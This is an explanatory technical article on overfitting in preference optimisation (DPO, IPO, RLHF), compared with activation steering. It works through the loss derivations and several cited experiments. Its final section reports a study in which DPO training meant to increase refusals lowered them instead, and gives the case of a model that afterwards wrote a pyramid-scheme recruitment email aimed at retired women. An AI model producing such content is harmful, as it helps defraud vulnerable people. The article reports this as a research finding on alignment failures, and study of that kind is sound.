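# Overfitting in preference optimisation, and how it compares with steering a model's internal activations

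## What preference training and activation steering each change

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses. Someone marks the better response in each pair, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards it. Activation steering usually leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it produces text. Researchers have used both methods to change a model's tone, truthfulness and readiness to refuse harmful requests, and both can do damage when overdone. In preference training, this damage is usually called overfitting. The model's measured fit to the marked pairs keeps improving while its responses get worse, lose fluency or drift towards answers that nobody marked as better.

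It is hard to tell which of the two methods is safer because they usually differ in two ways at once. Preference training changes the weights, normally by minimising a loss function. Steering changes activations at one layer, often without any training. Either distinction could account for a difference in results. Direct comparisons are also scarce. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

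### From comparisons to an objective

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

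Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the log-probability of example responses, token by token. Its objective has no term for a worse response.

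A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). Pairs are comparatively easy to collect because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. One widely used dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair.

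To get from comparisons to something that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

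Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 per cent. A difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent and 4.6 gives about 99, but no finite difference gives 100. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

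Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, while a penalty holds it near the reference model, the version from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

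The first term is the average reward of the responses the model generates. The second is the KL divergence, the average over those same responses of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much additional reward offsets each unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

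This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$, which equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1. With $\beta=1$ the optimal model produces the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta=0.1$ about 22,000 times as often.

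Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. If $M_\theta$ stands for the margin, that is, how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does,

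$$M_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

then the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)\big].$$

DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to generate text during training. Its results were good enough to make it popular. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

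The RLHF penalty applies to whatever the model currently generates. DPO removes this sampling and uses the reference model only for its probabilities for the two responses in each pair, so no term of the loss directly measures how far the trained model has moved on any other response. The two methods provably share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly, but this does not determine where a training run on a finite set of pairs will end up.

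The gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front, $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$, sets the strength of this push. It is near 1 for a pair that the model still ranks wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training, when the trained and reference models are the same, it is exactly one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

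So $\beta$ also determines how large a margin must grow before a pair has little effect on training. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 46. By then, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about $10^{20}$ times what it was under the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the weight falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, when the ratio has grown by a factor of only 100. The weight never reaches zero. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, it can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected one falls further. When the chosen response becomes less probable as the margin grows, this is called likelihood displacement.

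### Activations, and three ways to edit them

Everything so far applies regardless of which numbers inside the model training can change. Training can usually change all the weights, but it can also be limited to a smaller set of numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation $\mathbf h$, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using weights that stay fixed once training ends. Much of this computation consists of linear steps $\mathbf h_{i+1}=\mathbf W\mathbf h_i+\mathbf b$, where $\mathbf W$ is a weight matrix and $\mathbf b$ is a bias. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

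Steering rests on an observation about these vectors. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, so that adding some amount of the direction makes the concept more prominent in the output. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues are careful not to claim that it holds for every concept, layer or model; they need only enough approximate linear structure for interventions to work in practice. The intervention itself is short:

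$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v.$$

The steering vector $\mathbf v$ sets the direction of the change, and the steering factor $\alpha$ sets its strength. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. DiffMean is the method of finding $\mathbf v$ that needs the least compute. It takes the mean activation over texts that show a concept and subtracts the mean over texts that do not, with no loss function or gradient steps.

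Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a weight matrix, but only within tight limits:

$$\mathbf h_{i+1}=(\mathbf W+\alpha\mathbf B\mathbf A)\,\mathbf h_i+\mathbf b.$$

Training leaves $\mathbf W$ frozen and adjusts $\mathbf A$, which has $r$ rows, and $\mathbf B$, which has $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small (4 in some of the steering experiments). After training, a developer can add the product $\mathbf B\mathbf A$ to $\mathbf W$, and the model runs as fast as before.

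LoReFT, short for low-rank representation fine-tuning, edits the activation directly, as a steering vector does, but the edit depends on the activation it finds. In column-vector notation:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+\alpha\,\mathbf R^{\top}(\mathbf P\mathbf h+\mathbf c-\mathbf R\mathbf h).$$

The $r$ rows of $\mathbf R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. $\mathbf R\mathbf h$ gives the activation's current coordinates along them, $\mathbf P\mathbf h+\mathbf c$ gives the target coordinates, and $\mathbf R^{\top}$ maps the difference back into the full space. With $\alpha=1$, the target coordinates replace the current ones, and the part of the activation perpendicular to all $r$ rows is unchanged. LoReFT applies this edit only at prompt tokens.

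*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that full changes to a weight matrix, LoRA and steering vectors all amount to adding some $\Delta\mathbf h$ to an activation. For an update to a matrix and its bias, $\Delta\mathbf h$ is $\alpha(\Delta\mathbf W\,\mathbf h_i+\Delta\mathbf b)$. For LoRA it is $\alpha\mathbf B\mathbf A\mathbf h_i$, and for a steering vector it is a constant, $\alpha\mathbf v$. A steering vector therefore adds the same vector to every activation whatever the prompt, while the other updates can shift activations in different directions for different inputs.

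The two methods also differ greatly in how many values they adjust. For a square weight matrix in a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable values, a rank-4 LoRA update has 32,768, and the full matrix with its bias has about 16.8 million. The model contains many such matrices. Steering has less room to memorise individual preference pairs because it has fewer adjustable values and adds the same vector whatever the input. This is a reason to expect less overfitting from steering, but not a guarantee, since a single direction can still be the wrong one.

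The shared formula leaves out some details that matter in training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, point out that steering vectors usually enter the residual stream after a layer has added its output, whereas a bias is applied inside the layer, before that addition, so gradients reach the two by different routes. Developers also routinely tune $\alpha$ for a steering vector after they have found it, but rarely do so for fine-tuned weights. The formula allows it for both, and Xu and colleagues did rescale weight and LoRA updates in the same way as vectors. It is therefore not quite fair to compare a steering vector at its best strength with a fine-tuned model whose strength was not adjusted after training.

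### Two choices, not one

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses, so the formula is the same whether training changes a billion weights or adds one vector at layer 20. The objective and the intervention site (the part of the model that changes) are therefore separate choices, and researchers have tried most combinations of the two.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced BiPO, which trains a steering vector with a DPO-like loss. Adding the vector should make the target behaviour more likely than its opposite, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The motivation was that vectors computed directly from differences in activations may not match the intended behaviour. Wu and colleagues then proposed RePS, a preference loss for steering that needs no reference model. They trained steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with each of three objectives,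 which were language modelling (the same as SFT), BiPO and RePS. Xu and colleagues used both SFT and RePS to train steering vectors, LoRA and one weight matrix per chosen layer, and also used DiffMean for the vectors.

| Objective | Weights | LoRA | LoReFT | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: difference of means | – | – | – | DiffMean (Xu and colleagues) |
| SFT | Ordinary fine-tuning; one matrix (Xu and colleagues) | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
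| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Possible | Possible | Adapted as BiPO |
| BiPO | Possible | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*; Wu and colleagues |
| RePS | One matrix (Xu and colleagues) | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |

"Possible" means that the loss does not rule out the combination. When people compare preference training with steering, they usually mean DPO on all the weights against DiffMean at one layer, which differ in both row and column. If the DiffMean model turns out more fluent, the cause might be the site or the absence of a preference loss. Separating the two requires a comparison within a single row or column, with the same strength, data and evaluation.

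### Four things called overfitting

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a recent overview of preference methods, describes DPO in its comparison table as "Simple, overfit-prone". In statistics, a model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample and so does worse on fresh data from the same source than on the training data. Researchers who work on preference training use the term for this and for at least three other problems.

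Fitting labels that agree only by chance is overfitting in the textbook sense. Suppose four people in five prefer response A to response B. With one label per pair, the dataset will most likely record A as the winner, with no sign that a fifth of people disagree. Three people asked independently will all choose A about half the time. If the training data recorded the 80 per cent correctly, the DPO loss for that pair would be lowest at a finite margin, $\beta M_\theta=1.4$. With unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same 80 per cent to argue that this can be a substantial problem for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and responses that hardly any pair has more than a few labels. More labels per pair would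 help. DiffMean has no margin to inflate, but it is also estimated from a sample, and with a few dozen texts the difference in means can pick up features that separate the two groups only by chance.

A model can also move far from the reference model despite the penalty, even when the labels are correct. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the closed-form solution then gives B a probability of zero at any value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe this as the penalty growing weaker as preferences become more deterministic. They call the result overfitting to the preference dataset, and the overview's remark about DPO refers to the same thing. Unlimited data would not fix it, because it is a property of the objective. The two problems tend to appear together because small samples often look unanimous when the population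 is not.

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on the training objective but gets worse on the quality that the objective was meant to stand for. Preference comparisons are always a proxy for that quality. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which of two summaries was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and a model trained on enough of these judgements would presumably learn to write them. Overfitting in the statistical sense is only part of the problem. More comparisons will improve a reward that is wrong because it came from too few, but if the raters themselves prefer the wrong thing, fitting their preferences perfectly makes the problem worse. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in dialogue quality during DPO training and left open whether it was an instance of over-optimisation.

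Another problem is behaviour that fails on new prompts or degrades the text there. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data markedly lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The paper describes this as overfitting, but a statistician would more likely call it forgetting, because the tests have little to do with the training data. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tried DPO on a puzzle task, shows why it helps to distinguish ordinary overfitting from failure on a different kind of data. On test puzzles from the same distribution as the training set, a larger $\beta$ made DPO more stable and reduced overfitting. On puzzles from a different distribution, DPO did no better than the SFT model, even with the best $\beta$.

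Steering can also fail on new prompts, even without any training. For example, a DiffMean vector that works well at moderate strength can make the model lose fluency at high strength.

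## When every label agrees: DPO on preferences that never vary

DPO gets its KL penalty through the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent a preference that everyone shares with finite rewards. In a paper first posted in October 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their critique of DPO on this limitation. They analyse the optimum of the DPO loss, propose a replacement loss, and run a few experiments on problems with three or four possible responses, but none on language models.

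### From certainty to an infinite reward

Suppose that every rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ approaches 1 only as its argument goes to infinity, so the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$. In the closed-form optimum, the two responses have the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

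Dividing an infinite gap by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the ratio is zero whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 1,000. The coefficient is meant to keep the model near the reference, but here it has no effect on where the optimum lies.

The problem begins before preferences become unanimous. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both amount to maximising the average of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ minus the KL penalty, where $q$ is the probability that the model's response beats a comparison response. Raising $q$ from 50 to 73 per cent increases this average about as much as raising it from 99 to 99.6 per cent, even though the first change turns an even contest into a clear win and the second only makes a near-certain win slightly more certain.

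Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If four people in five prefer $y_1$, five independent labels will all favour it about 33 per cent of the time ($0.8^5$). In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out how this apparent unanimity affects the optimum when no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. For any $\beta$, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero. The loss does not determine where that probability goes, so nearly all the probability can end up on responses that appear nowhere in the data, leaving almost none for the chosen responses. No language model has a separate parameter for each response, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions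 of weights, trained on one or a few labels per pair, is close enough to this case.

In the two-response case, DPO learns the same policy as RLHF would with no KL penalty, which always produces the response with the highest reward. The fifth of people who prefer $y_2$ never get it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls this preference collapse and cites work showing that it most affects groups underrepresented in the preference data.

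### A squared loss with a fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps the KL penalty but replaces $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ with $q$ itself. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, even a unanimous preference can offset only a limited amount of divergence. Write $\mu$ for the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and $p(y\succ\mu)$ for the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from it. The objective is

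$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$. This is the RLHF objective with $p(y\succ\mu)$ as the reward, so the same closed form applies:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting removes the normalising constant, as in DPO, and gives the margin at the optimum:

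$$M^*(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}.$$

Training could fit this margin by squared error if anyone knew $p(y\succ\mu)$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for the difference between the two probabilities. Replacing it with 1 when $y$ won and 0 when $y$ lost changes the average loss only by a constant. Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. In one order the target for the margin is $1/\tau$ and in the other it is 0, and the average of the two squared errors is

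$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(M_\theta-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+M_\theta^2\Big]=\Big(M_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

The last term does not depend on the model, which leaves

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(M_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the IPO loss rises once the margin passes $1/(2\tau)$, so training then reduces the margin.

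The difference is easiest to see when there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The table shows the probability that each method's optimum assigns to $y_1$ when all the labels favour it and when 80 per cent do.

| $\beta$ or $\tau$ | DPO, unanimous | DPO, 80 per cent | IPO, unanimous | IPO, 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
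| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.95 |

If the true preference is 80 per cent and five labels happen to agree, the probability that DPO gives the preferred response rises from 0.80 to 1 at $\beta=1$, while IPO's rises from 0.57 to 0.62 at $\tau=1$. IPO can produce a nearly deterministic model, but only if the developer chooses a small $\tau$.

### The bandit experiments

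These calculations concern the optimum, which a training run might never reach. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore trained small models on bandit problems, in which the model gets no prompt and chooses among a few responses. Each response had one adjustable score. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, training for 18,000 steps each time.

Their first dataset had three responses and one label for each pair: $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$. DPO converged to a policy that always chose $a$ at every regularisation strength they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as $\tau$ increased. In IPO's closed-form solution, the probability of $a$ is about 0.45 at $\tau=1$ and 0.96 at $\tau=0.1$.

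The second experiment tested a response that never wins a comparison. Such responses are common in real data, where there are so many possible responses and so few labels that most responses appear only once or twice. DPO reportedly drove the probability of this response to zero at every $\tau$, while under IPO theAMOUNT of the drop depended on $\tau$. The dataset as printed cannot have produced this result, because it contains only one pair, labelled once in each direction. The losing response is a third one that isn't in the data, so neither loss would change its score. The claim about DPO is still sound, because lowering the probability of a response that always loses always reduces the DPO loss.

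In the last experiment, the preferences among four responses partly formed a cycle. The fourth response beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time. The first beat the second 99 per cent of the time but usually lost to the other two. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, which the paper attributes to the first response's 99 per cent win rate over the second. This result is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the DPO optimum ranks responses by their total win probability, which is 2.25 for the fourth response and 1.49 for the first. Uneven sampling or an unfinished run might explain the discrepancy. The first experiment is better evidence, and its results match the mathematics for models with a separate score for each response.

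### Other ways to keep the margin finite

RLHF fits its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so in theory unanimous labels should cause the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reply that developers regularise reward models, which in practice stay underfitted and never reach the infinite values. A finite reward gap makes the KL penalty effective again. If the reward model stops at a gap of 3 for a unanimous pair, the optimum in the two-response example gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.95 at $\beta=1$ and 0.57 at $\beta=10$. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the original paper, also describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation. This explanation is plausible, but the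 bandit experiments do not test it.

Fisch and colleagues put the idea into practice by training a reward model and then fitting the language model to it. For each pair, they minimised the squared error between $\beta M_\theta$ and the difference between the two rewards. In a more cautious version, they trained against several plausible reward models at once. Both versions performed about as well as existing direct methods when the preference data were unbiased. With biased data, they did better than DPO and IPO, especially the cautious version.

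Early stopping is simpler. In the two-response example, under plain gradient descent, DPO's margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so any run of ordinary length ends at a finite margin. $\beta$ matters here because it determines how soon the gradient from a pair shrinks. Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change that solution. This explains how a larger $\beta$ could reduce overfitting in the puzzle experiments even though it doesn't change the optimum for unanimous labels.

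Label smoothing does change the destination. It treats each label as having a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, so the loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta M_\theta),$$

which is lowest at $\beta M_\theta=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 2.2. The optimum in the two-response example then gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.90 at $\beta=1$ and 0.55 at $\beta=10$. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the odds in favour of $y_1$ still reach about 3.5 billion to one, a finite limit that would hardly restrain a real model.

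Labelling errors have a similar effect if there are enough labels. According to a formula in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), if a share $\gamma$ of the labels is random, DPO with unlimited data learns a probability of $1-\gamma/2$ for a preference that is actually certain. With 8 per cent random labels, that probability is 96 per cent. The paper counts this as a bias in DPO, but the bias also keeps the margin finite. Labelling errors don't have this benefit when each pair has only one label, because an infinite margin in the wrong direction minimises the loss on a wrongly labelled pair.

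There are many other variants. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists extensions for noisy labels, soft preferences and adaptive margins. Some methods train against the worst case among datasets similar to the one collected. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that this can make training too conservative, because it may focus on cases that hardly matter in practice.

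### What IPO leaves uncontrolled

IPO limits the margin between two responses, but this does not keep the whole distribution near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged.

An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives a small example of the same problem. There are three responses with equal reference probabilities, but the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If everyone prefers $y_1$ and $\tau=1$, IPO requires $y_1$ to be 1.65 times as probable as $y_2$. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.0062, 0.0038 and 0.99, which put almost all the probability on a response that no rater saw. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the sampled responses cover everything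 the reference model can produce, which no finite dataset for a language model comes close to doing.

The effect on the other responses then depends on how training generalises. In a bandit where each response has its own score, gradient descent would not change the score of $y_3$. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, so training on one pair can affect any of them. The importance-sampling paper adds a term that trains the model on the data used to build the reference model, which gives some control over responses outside the preference pairs.

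IPO also sets the same target for every labelled pair, however strong the preference. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that this strengthens the training signal for hard pairs, where the true reward gap is small, and weakens it for easy ones. Rho also warns that a uniform target can be too cautious on the more informative pairs. If each pair has only one label, a pair on which everyone agrees and a pair on which raters would split 55 to 45 both get a target of $\tau M_\theta=\tfrac12$, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference of 62 per cent.

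The stronger signal for hard pairs disappears as labels accumulate. With many labels on the 55 to 45 pair, the opposing targets mostly cancel, and the average target for $\tau M_\theta$ is 0.05. The Bradley-Terry reward gap for the same pair is 0.2, so IPO understates the preference. The main drawback of the uniform target is that IPO cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak one until it has several labels for a pair, or enough similar pairs to learn from.

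Rho used a reward model to weight each pair individually and reported better results than DPO, IPO and another adaptive method on a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model. This approach needs the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

### How the choice of comparisons shapes the optimum

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the language model can represent any set of probabilities, DPO's optimum with unlimited data does not depend on how often each pair appears. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this is no longer true when the language model has too few parameters to represent the true rewards. DPO then fits the most common comparisons best, which makes its fit to the others worse.

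Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. The best response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, and the average reward falls. This happens even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

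This matters for steering, which Gopalan and colleagues did not study. A single steering vector has far fewer adjustable values than the full set of weights, so it is more likely to be unable to represent the true rewards. The same limitation can keep margins from growing without limit, because one vector cannot satisfy every pair if the pairs pull it in different directions.

The choice of comparisons affects IPO's result even when the model can represent any policy, because the closed-form solution depends on $\mu$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO does not rank it first.

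Suppose $A$ beats both $B$ and $C$ 60 per cent of the time, and $B$ beats $C$ 95 per cent of the time. With uniform sampling, $B$ wins 62 per cent of its comparisons on average and $A$ wins 57 per cent (counting a comparison with itself as one half), so IPO favours $B$. If $A$ makes up 60 per cent of the sampled responses, the averages become 54 per cent for $A$ and 53 per cent for $B$, so IPO favours $A$. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO keeps the right order under any sampling, but sampling the better responses more often can still widen the gaps between them and make the model's output less varied.

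Developers often sample new responses from the model they have just trained, collect preferences on them and train again. Calandriello and colleagues show that if IPO samples from the current model and the reference stays fixed, its optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models. Each model scores higher when its response is preferred and lower when it moves away from the reference. At the equilibrium, neither can raise its score by changing alone. The result no longer depends on which responses were in an old dataset.

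Replacing the reference model after each round is riskier. In the two-response example with unanimous labels, each round of IPO adds $1/(2\tau)$ to the log-odds of $y_1$. At $\tau=1$, ten rounds raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.993, the same change as a single round at $\tau=0.1$. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. Chen and colleagues prove that when the reference is always the latest model and preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the trained model ends up giving all its probability to the top response. If preferences form a cycle, its probabilities can oscillate indefinitely.

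They also simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. They used 4,924 sets of four responses with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. The simulations tracked only the probabilities of the four responses, without training a language model. Outputs became more concentrated in the ordered sets and oscillated more in the cyclic ones when the simulations relied more on the latest model as the reference, made stronger updates, or sampled a larger share of responses from the current model. They found the same two failures in their analysis of DPO.

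## Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

The three-response example showed algebraically that IPO can hold the margin between two responses at its target while nearly all the probability goes to a third. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found something close to this in real language models. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests more often, but both refused less often afterwards.

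### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline. They used about 370 for training and kept the rest for testing. The two models they trained, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one, though choosing at random gave similar results. They then trained each model with one pass of DPO over the data, using $\beta=0.1$.

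The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The models did worse even on the prompts they had trained on, so this is not overfitting in the textbook sense. One of these prompts asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined twice in nearly the same words before training, but wrote the email afterwards.

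Safety training often has to balance refusals against helpfulness, but here refusal was the only goal. Refusal rates probably fell because of the make-up of the data. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so for each of these pairs DPO trained the model against a good refusal. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had on the full data.

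Replacing DPO with IPO did not help. With the coefficient $\tau$ at 0.01, IPO's target margin was 50. Reaching that margin requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, so the target placed little practical limit on training.

The size of the drop probably depends on the training settings, and a lower learning rate might have made it smaller. Razin and colleagues used the largest rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments.

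### How both responses can lose probability

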